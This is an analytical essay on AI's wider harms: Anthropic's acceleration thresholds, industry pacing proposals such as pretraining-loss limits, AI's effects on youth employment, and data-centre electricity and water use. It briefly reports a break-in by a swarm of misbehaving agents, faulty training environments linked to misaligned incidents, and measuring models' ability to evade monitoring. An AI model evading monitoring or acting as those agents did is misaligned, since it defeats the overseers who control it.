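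A revision in July 2026 narrowed the threshold further. Anthropic won't consider it crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend may simply continue. Mowshowitz reports that the August document describes the worst case as thousandfold to ten-billionfold growth in a year, which makes a doubling an early warning. Providing an early warning is sensible, but it is a different purpose from measuring Anthropic's effect on the rest of the industry.

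The threshold may be too high even for its own purpose. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

### One month at a time

The usual defence of a single release is that its marginal risk is small, because other companies are about to offer something similar. This defence is weaker when the risk is speeding up AI development, because the competitors' schedules used as the baseline are partly a reaction to the company's own earlier releases.

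Suppose two laboratories each normally spend twelve months on a new model. One hears that the other will finish in month 12, so it releases its own in month 11. Its assessors correctly report that it has brought the new capability forward by one month. The other laboratory responds by planning its next model for ten months, and its assessors also report a one-month acceleration. After six such moves, a new model arrives every six months instead of every twelve, but no assessor has reported an acceleration of more than one month.

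Neither laboratory can fix this alone. If one goes back to twelve months, the other will release first, and the world will gain little time. This collective action problem led Anthropic to drop its promise to be acceptably safe whatever other developers do.

Anthropic sets conditions on the marginal-risk defence. If it finds that AI like its own poses a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it has to publish a comparison with competitors, explain the benefits and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the defence is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, must both approve the report. These rules make the argument harder to use casually, but they don't set a level of industry-wide risk above which it no longer justifies going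 ahead.

### Is faster development a harm?

Economists usually welcome companies learning from one another. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated that research by American companies was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it. By that reasoning, a rival that copies a good idea from Anthropic makes useful AI cheaper, and governments should want more of this copying.

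But the estimate covers ordinary research, where the knowledge that spreads is rarely dangerous in itself. In AI, the methods that make a model a better assistant may also make it better at hacking, and they may spread faster than the methods for controlling it. The presumption in favour of spillovers is therefore a reasonable starting point for a model that answers customer complaints, but a weak one if the model can hack into power stations.

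Anthropic itself was undecided in February. It listed three ways in which acceleration could raise the risks of AI, all of them about lost time. Researchers have less time to study models that are advanced enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, developers have less time to improve their safeguards, and the rest of the world has less time to adapt and pass laws. It also listed three ways in which acceleration could lower the risks:

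- it could preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states;
- it could mean that people build very advanced AI with roughly today's methods, which Anthropic thought less likely than some alternatives to give AI dangerous goals;
- it could mean that very advanced AI arrives before computing hardware is as plentiful as it could be, which would limit how suddenly things change.

These reassurances are hard to reconcile with how Anthropic says it speeds up others. Distillation and leaks help whoever copies the model, including companies in authoritarian states, so they shrink a lead instead of preserving it. Reserving computing power leads suppliers to build more, which makes hardware more plentiful. The argument about today's methods is the least affected, but it has weakened over time. Those methods now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks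 and receives rewards, and Anthropic's chief science officer has since warned that this stage may be the riskier one.

By September the company's chief executive had taken a firmer view, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or hacking from the weaker models of the time. They can learn much more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

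This is a good argument that the sign of the effect can change. Speeding up AI development by a month may have lost very little safety research in 2023 but could lose a lot now. Amodei still rejects stopping altogether, because he wants the benefits of AI and fears that authoritarian states would build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disagrees with him about the value of leading. He argues that when a company races ahead to set a good example, others copy its speed as well as its safety practices, which isn't worth it if those practices are still inadequate.

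### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains three promises designed for a race.

| If Anthropic has strong or clear evidence that ... | ... it promises to |
|---|---|
| it has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close | delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
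| every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Conditional promises suit this problem better than unconditional ones. A company that fears falling behind if it slows down alone can at least agree to slow down when it would lose nothing by doing so. If two developers made the promise about matching safety, each would also have a reason to show the other that its safeguards were good.

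But the promises to delay don't cover the most likely case, a close race with at least one careless competitor. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. They also require evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic admits it will often lack enough information to tell whether a promise applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the choice with the company.

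### Holding back models and findings

A developer can also avoid helping its rivals by keeping its advances private. Anthropic once seemed inclined to do this. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the model of that name, Amodei gave the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post describes this as the company's general attitude in about 2022, not a firm public promise.

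Axios reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, though the company was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for withholding the model, including that it was built for internal work, that it was too dangerous to release, and that releasing it would speed up others.

Keeping a model private prevents customers from distilling it and gives investors less to be excited about, but the developer can still use it to build the next model. If a company withholds its best model for a year while its researchers use it every day, it may slow its competitors and speed itself up, and outsiders will know less about what AI can do.

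Secrecy also makes the risk harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but removing the evidence to limit one harm also took away much of what the public would need to judge another. Anthropic did let METR say which evidence was missing and whether it mattered to the findings.

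### A speed limit for the industry

If the problem is that each company treats the others' pace as fixed, the obvious remedy is to set the pace for all of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes pacing within one company, where managers choose safety over speed, from pacing across the industry, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. A common limit applies directly to the speed of development, so nobody has to work out how many weeks one company's release took off another's schedule.

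Amodei's September plan has three steps. Outside evaluators get access similar to employees', companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

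Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure progress. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If a model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average across tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Developers would promise not to go below a set loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

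Davidmanheim objects that companies' figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two equally good models both give the next word a probability of one quarter, each has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, for the word. A model that treats the word as a single token has a loss per token of 1.39, while one that splits it into two has a loss per token of about 0.69. A lower limit of 0.7 per token would stop the second model but leave the first well above the limit. Measuring loss per character would solve this particular problem.

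Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. But he argued that loss has three other drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the post's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, respectively, on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through.

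Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's capabilities. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that an extremely capable model could surely do without the letter Z. A model that never produced a Z would predict ordinary text badly, but it could still write software or plan an attack. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it is a definite number.

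Limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also raised another way around the limit, which is that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models and then leap ahead when the wait ended.

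Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The combination would be harder to cheat, since a model without the letter Z would still do well on a test of overall capability. Companies would also have more to argue about, because they would have to agree on four measures and on what to do when the measures conflict.

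Regulators could limit the inputs to AI development instead of measuring its outputs. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities, which again requires the boundary that Hendrycks and Mazeika tried to draw. They exempt narrow safety work, among other things, so that companies can use their remaining computing power to make models safer. They admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Some useful safety research would therefore have to compete with new models for the same limited computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish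 how they divide up their computing power, which a regulator would need to know to enforce such a limit.

Competitors that agree to slow down may also break competition law, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination will need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. A limit that held every company at its current pace would tend to protect that lead. This is a reason for someone other than the leading company to set the limit, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

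## How sure is labour displacement, and does it count as a harm?

Economists can count jobs, unlike the weeks that one AI release takes off a competitor's schedule. By late 2026, several large studies of AI's effect on employment had found no mass unemployment. They disagree about how much harder it has become for people in their early twenties to get office jobs, and about whether AI is the cause.

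### The payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms, month by month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

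Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

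The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Exposed young workers did not leave or lose their jobs any faster than others, and base pay hardly changed. The fall is concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Young workers have not seen the same fall in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Fewer than one in ten workers are aged 22 to 25, and about 57% of those were in the two exposed groups at the start. An 11% fall in employment among young workers in these two groups therefore removes less than 0.7% of all jobs in the sample, which a study of total employment could easily miss.

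Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found similar evidence in American government records that match workers to employers. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that researchers have found similar effects on hiring in Britain.

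### Studies that find little

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, members of a Yale University Budget Lab team that studied the whole labour market explain that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the occupations it threatens most should shrink. They found that the mix of occupations stayed stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence against a general upheaval up to the summer of 2025, but it is little evidence about a small age group or the more capable models that came later.

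Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a study for Anthropic, changed the measure of exposure by counting a task only if a language model could speed it up and people were already using Claude for it at work. They gave half weight to uses where a person stays involved. In computer and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks, but Claude covered only 33%.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who had no exposure, and found no clear divergence since late 2022. Their method can detect a difference of roughly one percentage point. A quarter of the American workforce is about 40 million people, so AI could have put 300,000 of them out of work without the method detecting it. They also looked at hiring, and found that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations 14%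 less often than in 2022, a drop that is only just statistically significant.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) ran the newest test of unemployment in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They looked at June to August 2026, reasoning that if AI were shutting graduates out, it would be most visible when a new class starts looking for work. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with the previous four summers, older graduates, or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but 2026 still didn't stand out. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that the share of recent graduates in jobs that need no degree has risen slightly in three years but is still lower than after the 2008 recession.

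Hiring can fall without unemployment rising, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may stay at university or work in a shop. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) tried to catch such cases by measuring each college major's exposure through the occupations its graduates usually entered. In the Census Bureau's September version of the paper, employment among graduates with the most exposed majors fell by 5 percentage points at first and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This may not show up in Fairlie and Wu's averages, since a good year for nurses could offset a bad one for computing graduates.

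The share of young workers can fall without their number falling. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses data from 41 countries to study foreign subsidiaries of companies that had adopted AI. The junior share of the workforce fell, mainly because the subsidiaries took on more senior staff. If a firm with 100 employees, 20 of them junior, adds 10 senior people, its junior share falls from 20% to about 18% even though no one has left.

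| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall by June 2026 |
| Brookings (Yale data) | Mix of occupations over time | Stable to mid-2025 |
| Anthropic | Unemployment of most exposed and unexposed workers | No clear difference |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates in summer 2026, earlier summers and other groups | No significant rise in unemployment |
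| Orr and colleagues | Graduates with more and less exposed majors | Lower employment and pay at first |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Firms that adopted AI and similar firms | Smaller junior share, more senior staff |

These results are compatible, because AI could be eliminating some entry-level office jobs while total employment does not fall and most people who would have taken those jobs find something else to do.

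### Interest rates, schooling and the pandemic

Even where young workers have clearly fared worse, AI may not be the reason. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs make firms hire less. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that respond similarly to interest rates, the decline for the young workers most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But they measured sensitivity using rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected goods-producing industries, so the measure may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

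Education makes more difference. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the decline was half as large, at about 9 points, and only marginally significant. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the larger figure wrongly attributes some of the pandemic's effect to AI. Or AI may be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

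The payroll sample may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in a large government survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to firms outside the ADP sample, which contains few very small businesses.

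Timing is the hardest evidence to interpret. Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was due even without AI. By late 2022, however, they were back at about their earlier position relative to other occupations, so a correction to the pandemic boom should not have lasted much longer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that these occupations kept falling for more than three years after that, even once interest rates had peaked.

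Larger estimates deserve more caution. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report's estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. The report's researchers say that interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap. The estimate also depends heavily on which years the trend is projected from.

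Employers' explanations are no more reliable. In March 2026, US employers attributed about a quarter of the 60,620 job cuts they announced to AI, more than to any other cause, according to figures Kandasamy cites. But managers who overhired may prefer to tell investors that AI is the reason for the cuts, and the figures leave out jobs that disappear because employers don't fill vacancies.

Some people have clearly lost work to AI, including translators whose clients switched to it. AI has probably also reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, though how much is uncertain. Nobody has established that it has reduced total employment.

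### What a lost job costs

Economists know much more about what happens to people after they lose a job. They usually study mass layoffs, because someone dismissed alone may already have been struggling, whereas in a factory closure good and bad workers alike lose their jobs. They then compare the earnings of these workers over time with those of similar people who kept their jobs.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in "Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers" (1993) that Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with a firm and left when it was in trouble were still earning about 25% less than expected six years later. Davis and von Wachter found in "Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss" (2011) that American men with at least three years at a firm lost 1.4 years' worth of earnings over the long run if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' worth if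 it was above 8%. For someone on $50,000 a year, those losses are $70,000 and $140,000, so the $50,000 loss assumed for each of the complaints staff may be too low.

How much each displaced worker loses depends partly on how many are displaced, which is disputed. If AI displaces a few clerks at a time in a healthy economy, most should find work fairly soon, but if it displaces many at once, they compete for the same vacancies and each loses more.

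The evidence on AI is mostly about people who never get a first job, and their position is different. The closest comparison is graduating in a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap halved within five years and disappeared within ten. Graduates whom AI keeps out of a first job may recover in the same way, but vacancies return after a recession, and they won't if AI permanently takes over junior work.

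### What the companies expect

The heads of some AI companies have long expected job losses. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said that the losses so far are smaller than he expected. Fairlie and Wu quote both, along with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense".

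In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) writes that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology", though it can't say how much. It says it is trying to prevent or minimise job losses and takes "no satisfaction in contributing to them", but that it doesn't slow down because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market".

This comes close to describing an accepted harm, because Anthropic foresees the harm, regrets it and continues. "Could" and "may" express less than the practical certainty that the Model Penal Code requires for knowledge, but the doubt in Anthropic's statement is mostly about how many people will lose work. If Huang sincerely believes that AI creates jobs, he hasn't accepted a harm, though he may be wrong.

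### Losses that pass through prices

Even if everyone agreed on how many jobs AI had taken, many economists would deny that the losses were a reason to intervene, because they come about through prices and competition. Economists call such an effect a *pecuniary externality*. If a new bakery opens and the old one has to cut its prices, the old baker loses exactly what her customers save on each loaf. If smoke from the new bakery makes the neighbours cough, nobody gains from that harm.

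Translation works the same way. Suppose a publisher pays a translator $500 for a manual. If competition from AI pushes her fee down to $300, she loses $200 and the publisher gains $200. If the publisher replaces her with a model that costs $50, it saves $450. She loses the $500, but if she uses the freed time for other work that pays $200, her net loss is $300. The publisher's gain exceeds her loss by $150, so society as a whole is better off.

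Courts have treated losses from competition in a similar way for centuries. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to lower their fees. The judges accepted that the schoolmasters had lost money but held that the rival had done them no legal wrong. Otherwise, every firm with a better product would owe damages to the firms it beat, and few people would try to develop better products.

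### When such losses are inefficient

The example assumes the translator finds other work. If she finds none and her free time is worth nothing to her, she loses the full $500, the publisher still gains only $450, and society is $50 worse off. In a textbook market this couldn't happen, because she would offer to do the manual for $49. In practice, minimum wages, contracts and custom stop pay from falling so far. The payroll study is consistent with this, since hiring of young people fell while starting pay hardly moved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention slow wage adjustment as one possible explanation.

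In "Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets" (1986), Greenwald and Stiglitz showed more generally that gains and losses through prices cancel out only when people can insure against every risk and both sides of each deal are equally well informed. Otherwise, some tax or subsidy would generally leave some people better off and nobody worse off. The labour market doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody sells insurance against one's occupation becoming obsolete. Their result implies that the market is unlikely to produce the best amount of automation, but not that it produces too much. It is also harder for a government to find the right tax or subsidy than to prove that one exists.

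"Inefficient Automation" (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025), which Anthropic cites in its framework, starts from the facts that displaced workers take time to move to a new occupation and find it hard to borrow without a wage.

Suppose a clerk normally earns and spends $50,000 a year. She loses her job, lives on $10,000 of benefits for a year, and then finds work at her old pay. If she could borrow without interest, she could spread the $40,000 loss over twenty years and spend $48,000 in each. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, so that each extra dollar matters less to someone who has more. The two losses of well-being are then:

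- with borrowing, 20 × ln(50 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.82
- without borrowing, ln(50 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.61

She loses the same income in both cases, but being unable to borrow nearly doubles the damage. Her employer's decision doesn't change, because it depends on her wage and the price of the software. Firms therefore automate as quickly as if every displaced worker had savings or credit to live on. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation down while workers are moving to new jobs, even if it doesn't want to redistribute income. This is one argument for taxing automation, though it is weaker where benefits are generous, and it supports a slower transition more than permanently less automation.

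The model also fits dismissals better than jobs that are never created. A graduate who has never had a salary has no income to lose, but may still have rent and loans to pay and even less chance of borrowing than a dismissed worker.

### The separate argument from fairness

An efficient change can still be unfair. When economists say that society gains $150 from replacing the translator, they mean that the publisher could pay her $300 to make up for her loss and still be better off. But the publisher doesn't have to pay her, and if it doesn't, she is left $300 worse off.

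Defenders of competition reply that a displaced worker has gained from other people's displacement all her life. Her food is cheap because tractors replaced farmhands, and she probably booked her last holiday without a travel agent. On this view, someone who accepts the benefits of a system that lets better methods replace worse ones has little standing to object when she is displaced herself. The reply is strong as long as most people gain more often than they lose and those who lose recover. It is much weaker for a worker who loses a quarter of his pay for years, and weaker still if the gains from AI go mainly to shareholders while the losses keep falling on the same few occupations.

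A complaint can be fair even if nobody did wrong. A publisher may have every right to use a model instead of a translator, and the translator may still be worse off than she would have been, which is what harm ordinarily means. By that standard, a graduate whom nobody hires because of AI is also harmed, even though he hasn't lost a job. Whether he has a claim on anyone is a separate question.

### Why nobody can trace the total to one product

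A claim must be made against someone, but displacement builds up across many products, as Kandasamy argues. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes effects on jobs as a systemic risk of AI, separate from misuse and malfunctions.

Job losses may happen at firms other than the one that buys the AI. Suppose two insurers each employ 100 claims clerks. The first buys a model that replaces 30 of them. It then cuts its premiums, wins customers from the second and hires 15 clerks to handle the extra business, so it now has 85. The second buys no AI, but it loses customers and dismisses 40 clerks, which leaves it with 60. Together they have lost 55 jobs. The second insurer would truthfully blame its job cuts on poor sales.

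A researcher who compared the two insurers would find that the one with AI had lost 15% of its clerks and the one without it 40%, and might conclude that AI protects jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this kind of problem, among others, affects studies of firms that adopt AI. The same problem could also make the firms in Chandar and Klein Teeselink's study look better than they should, if they grew by taking business from the firms in the comparison group.

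Comparing occupations instead of firms avoids part of the difficulty, because both insurers' clerks count as exposed. But it produces a figure for claims clerks in general, which isn't linked to any supplier. ADP's data are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which employers use AI. Better records would help show which employers use which systems, but they couldn't settle how to divide responsibility for the second insurer's 40 dismissals between the model's developer, the rival that bought it and the customers who switched to save money.

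## What is known about AI's use of electricity, water and land?

Electricity use is easier to trace than the 40 jobs lost at the second insurer, because the electricity reaches a known building through a meter. But a risk assessment can still leave out a harm that is easy to trace. Bengio and colleagues covered environmental effects in the 2025 edition of their safety report but not in the 2026 edition, which they narrowed to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving the broader effects to other assessments.

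### Totals and AI's share

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that advises governments on energy. Its overview, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a thousand gigawatt-hours). About 550 of the 100-megawatt data centres described earlier would use that much in a year.

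Data centres also run email, online banking and video streaming, and most of the electricity they use goes to services like these. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, the data scientist Ritchie explains that the IEA attributes 155 TWh to centres that specialise in AI. She estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity.

| | 2025 | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh | About 465 TWh |
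| Other data centres | 330 TWh | About 485 TWh |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| Share of the world's electricity | 1.5% | About 3% |

The split is approximate, since an ordinary data centre may also run a translation model. The 2030 total is more certain than most forecasts. Ritchie notes that all four IEA scenarios are within about 100 TWh of the central one in that year, because construction takes years and shortages of chips and grid connections limit new capacity. After 2030 the scenarios diverge. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, has a slightly higher figure for 2030 of about 1,000 TWh.

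Lists of proposed projects are a much worse guide. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed British data centres could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country uses at its peak. Developers will not build all of them, and they often request bigger grid connections than the ones they do build need at first.

### What Google and Mistral measured

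Google has published one of the most detailed measurements by a large developer. For *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that ran Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. It also caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide and evaporated 0.26 millilitres of water.

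The electricity figure includes cooling and idle machines kept ready for busy periods. If the researchers had counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, it would have been 0.10 watt-hours. They left out training, users' own devices and networks outside Google's control. Their water figure covers only cooling at the data centres, not the water that power stations use.

The median also hides the effect of the most demanding prompts. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few such prompts would distort an average. That is sensible for describing a typical prompt, but a yearly total depends on the average. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one uses 100, the median is still 0.24 while the average is 1.24.

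The French developer Mistral commissioned a life-cycle study that also covers training and hardware manufacturing. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* reports 1.14 grams of emissions and 45 millilitres of water for a reply of 400 tokens, about 300 words. Those figures are 38 times Google's for emissions and 173 times Google's for water. Most of the gap may come from what each company counted, so the comparison doesn't show that Google's model is that much cleaner. Mistral left out users' devices too. Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on the study, warns that manufacturing accounts for a significant share of the footprint but is hard to measure precisely because little data is available.

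Mistral also reported total emissions of 20,400 tonnes and water use of 281,000 cubic metres for training its Large 2 model and 18 months of use. Those emissions would average about 20 grams per reply over one billion replies, or 2 grams over ten billion. A footprint per reply that includes training therefore means little unless the developer also gives the number of replies.

### From one prompt to a year

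Suppose that an assistant answers one billion text prompts a day at Google's median. Over a year it uses

0.24 Wh × 1 billion × 365 = 87.6 GWh,

exactly a tenth of what the 100-megawatt data centre uses.

The emissions depend on how they are counted. The grids that supplied Google in 2024 emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. Google also buys carbon-free electricity, sometimes from wind or solar farms far from its data centres, and subtracting these purchases lowers the figure to 94 grams. The year's electricity causes 30,200 tonnes of emissions at the higher rate and 8,200 tonnes at the lower. Making the hardware adds up to 3,700 tonnes. The lower figure is a fair measure of Google's effect if its contracts led someone to build a wind farm, but not if the wind farm would have run anyway. Cooling evaporates 95 million litres of water (0.26 millilitres × 365 billion).

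Suppose one request in a hundred is a task for an AI agent, which plans its work and calls a model several times. Ritchie allows 100 watt-hours for a demanding agent task, half for the chips and half for the rest of the data centre.

| One billion requests a day, for a year | All text prompts | 1% agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average electricity per request | 0.24 Wh | 1.24 Wh |
| Electricity | 88 GWh | 452 GWh |
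| Emissions, after clean-power purchases | 8,200 tonnes | 42,000 tonnes |
| Emissions, at the local grids' average | 30,200 tonnes | 156,000 tonnes |
| Cooling water | 95 million litres | 490 million litres |

The choice of accounting method changes the emissions by a factor of 3.7. Agents make up only 1% of requests but raise every row by a factor of five, and at 10% of requests the factor would be above 40. The mix of tasks therefore matters most. An agent that works on software for hours could use far more than 100 watt-hours.

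Developers publish very little about how AI's electricity use divides among its different uses. Ritchie calculates that ten billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Training explains some of the rest, but even the largest models reportedly take less than 1 TWh each to train. She thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people hardly notice, in search results, advertising, translation and social media feeds. Nobody outside the companies can check this. EU law requires developers to record a model's energy use, but not to publish it.

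### Which effects are sure

A data centre is certain to use electricity, but its emissions are less certain because they depend on how that electricity is generated. If a 100-megawatt centre uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year from efficient gas plants, which emit about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, its annual emissions are about 350,000 tonnes. Coal would more than double that figure, and nuclear or hydroelectric power would cut it to almost nothing.

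The sources of data centres' electricity will vary a lot between countries. Kitson reports that the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, coal nearly half for Chinese AI centres, and renewables around 70% in the European Union. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% while their electricity use doubles, so each kilowatt-hour would produce about 15% less in emissions than now. The climate damage falls on people everywhere, including many who never use AI.

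Water use depends on the cooling system. Many data centres evaporate water for cooling because this takes less electricity than using air alone. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google evaporates 80% of the water it withdraws, and that it will normally use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce. A site with evaporative cooling is certain to withdraw water, but whether this harms anyone depends on the season and the source. Demand for cooling peaks in hot weather, when rivers are often low and farmers also need water.

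The power stations that supply data centres also use water, usually in a different place. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed roughly 800 billion more. Air cooling usually needs more electricity, so a company that switches to it may move part of its water use to the places where that electricity is generated.

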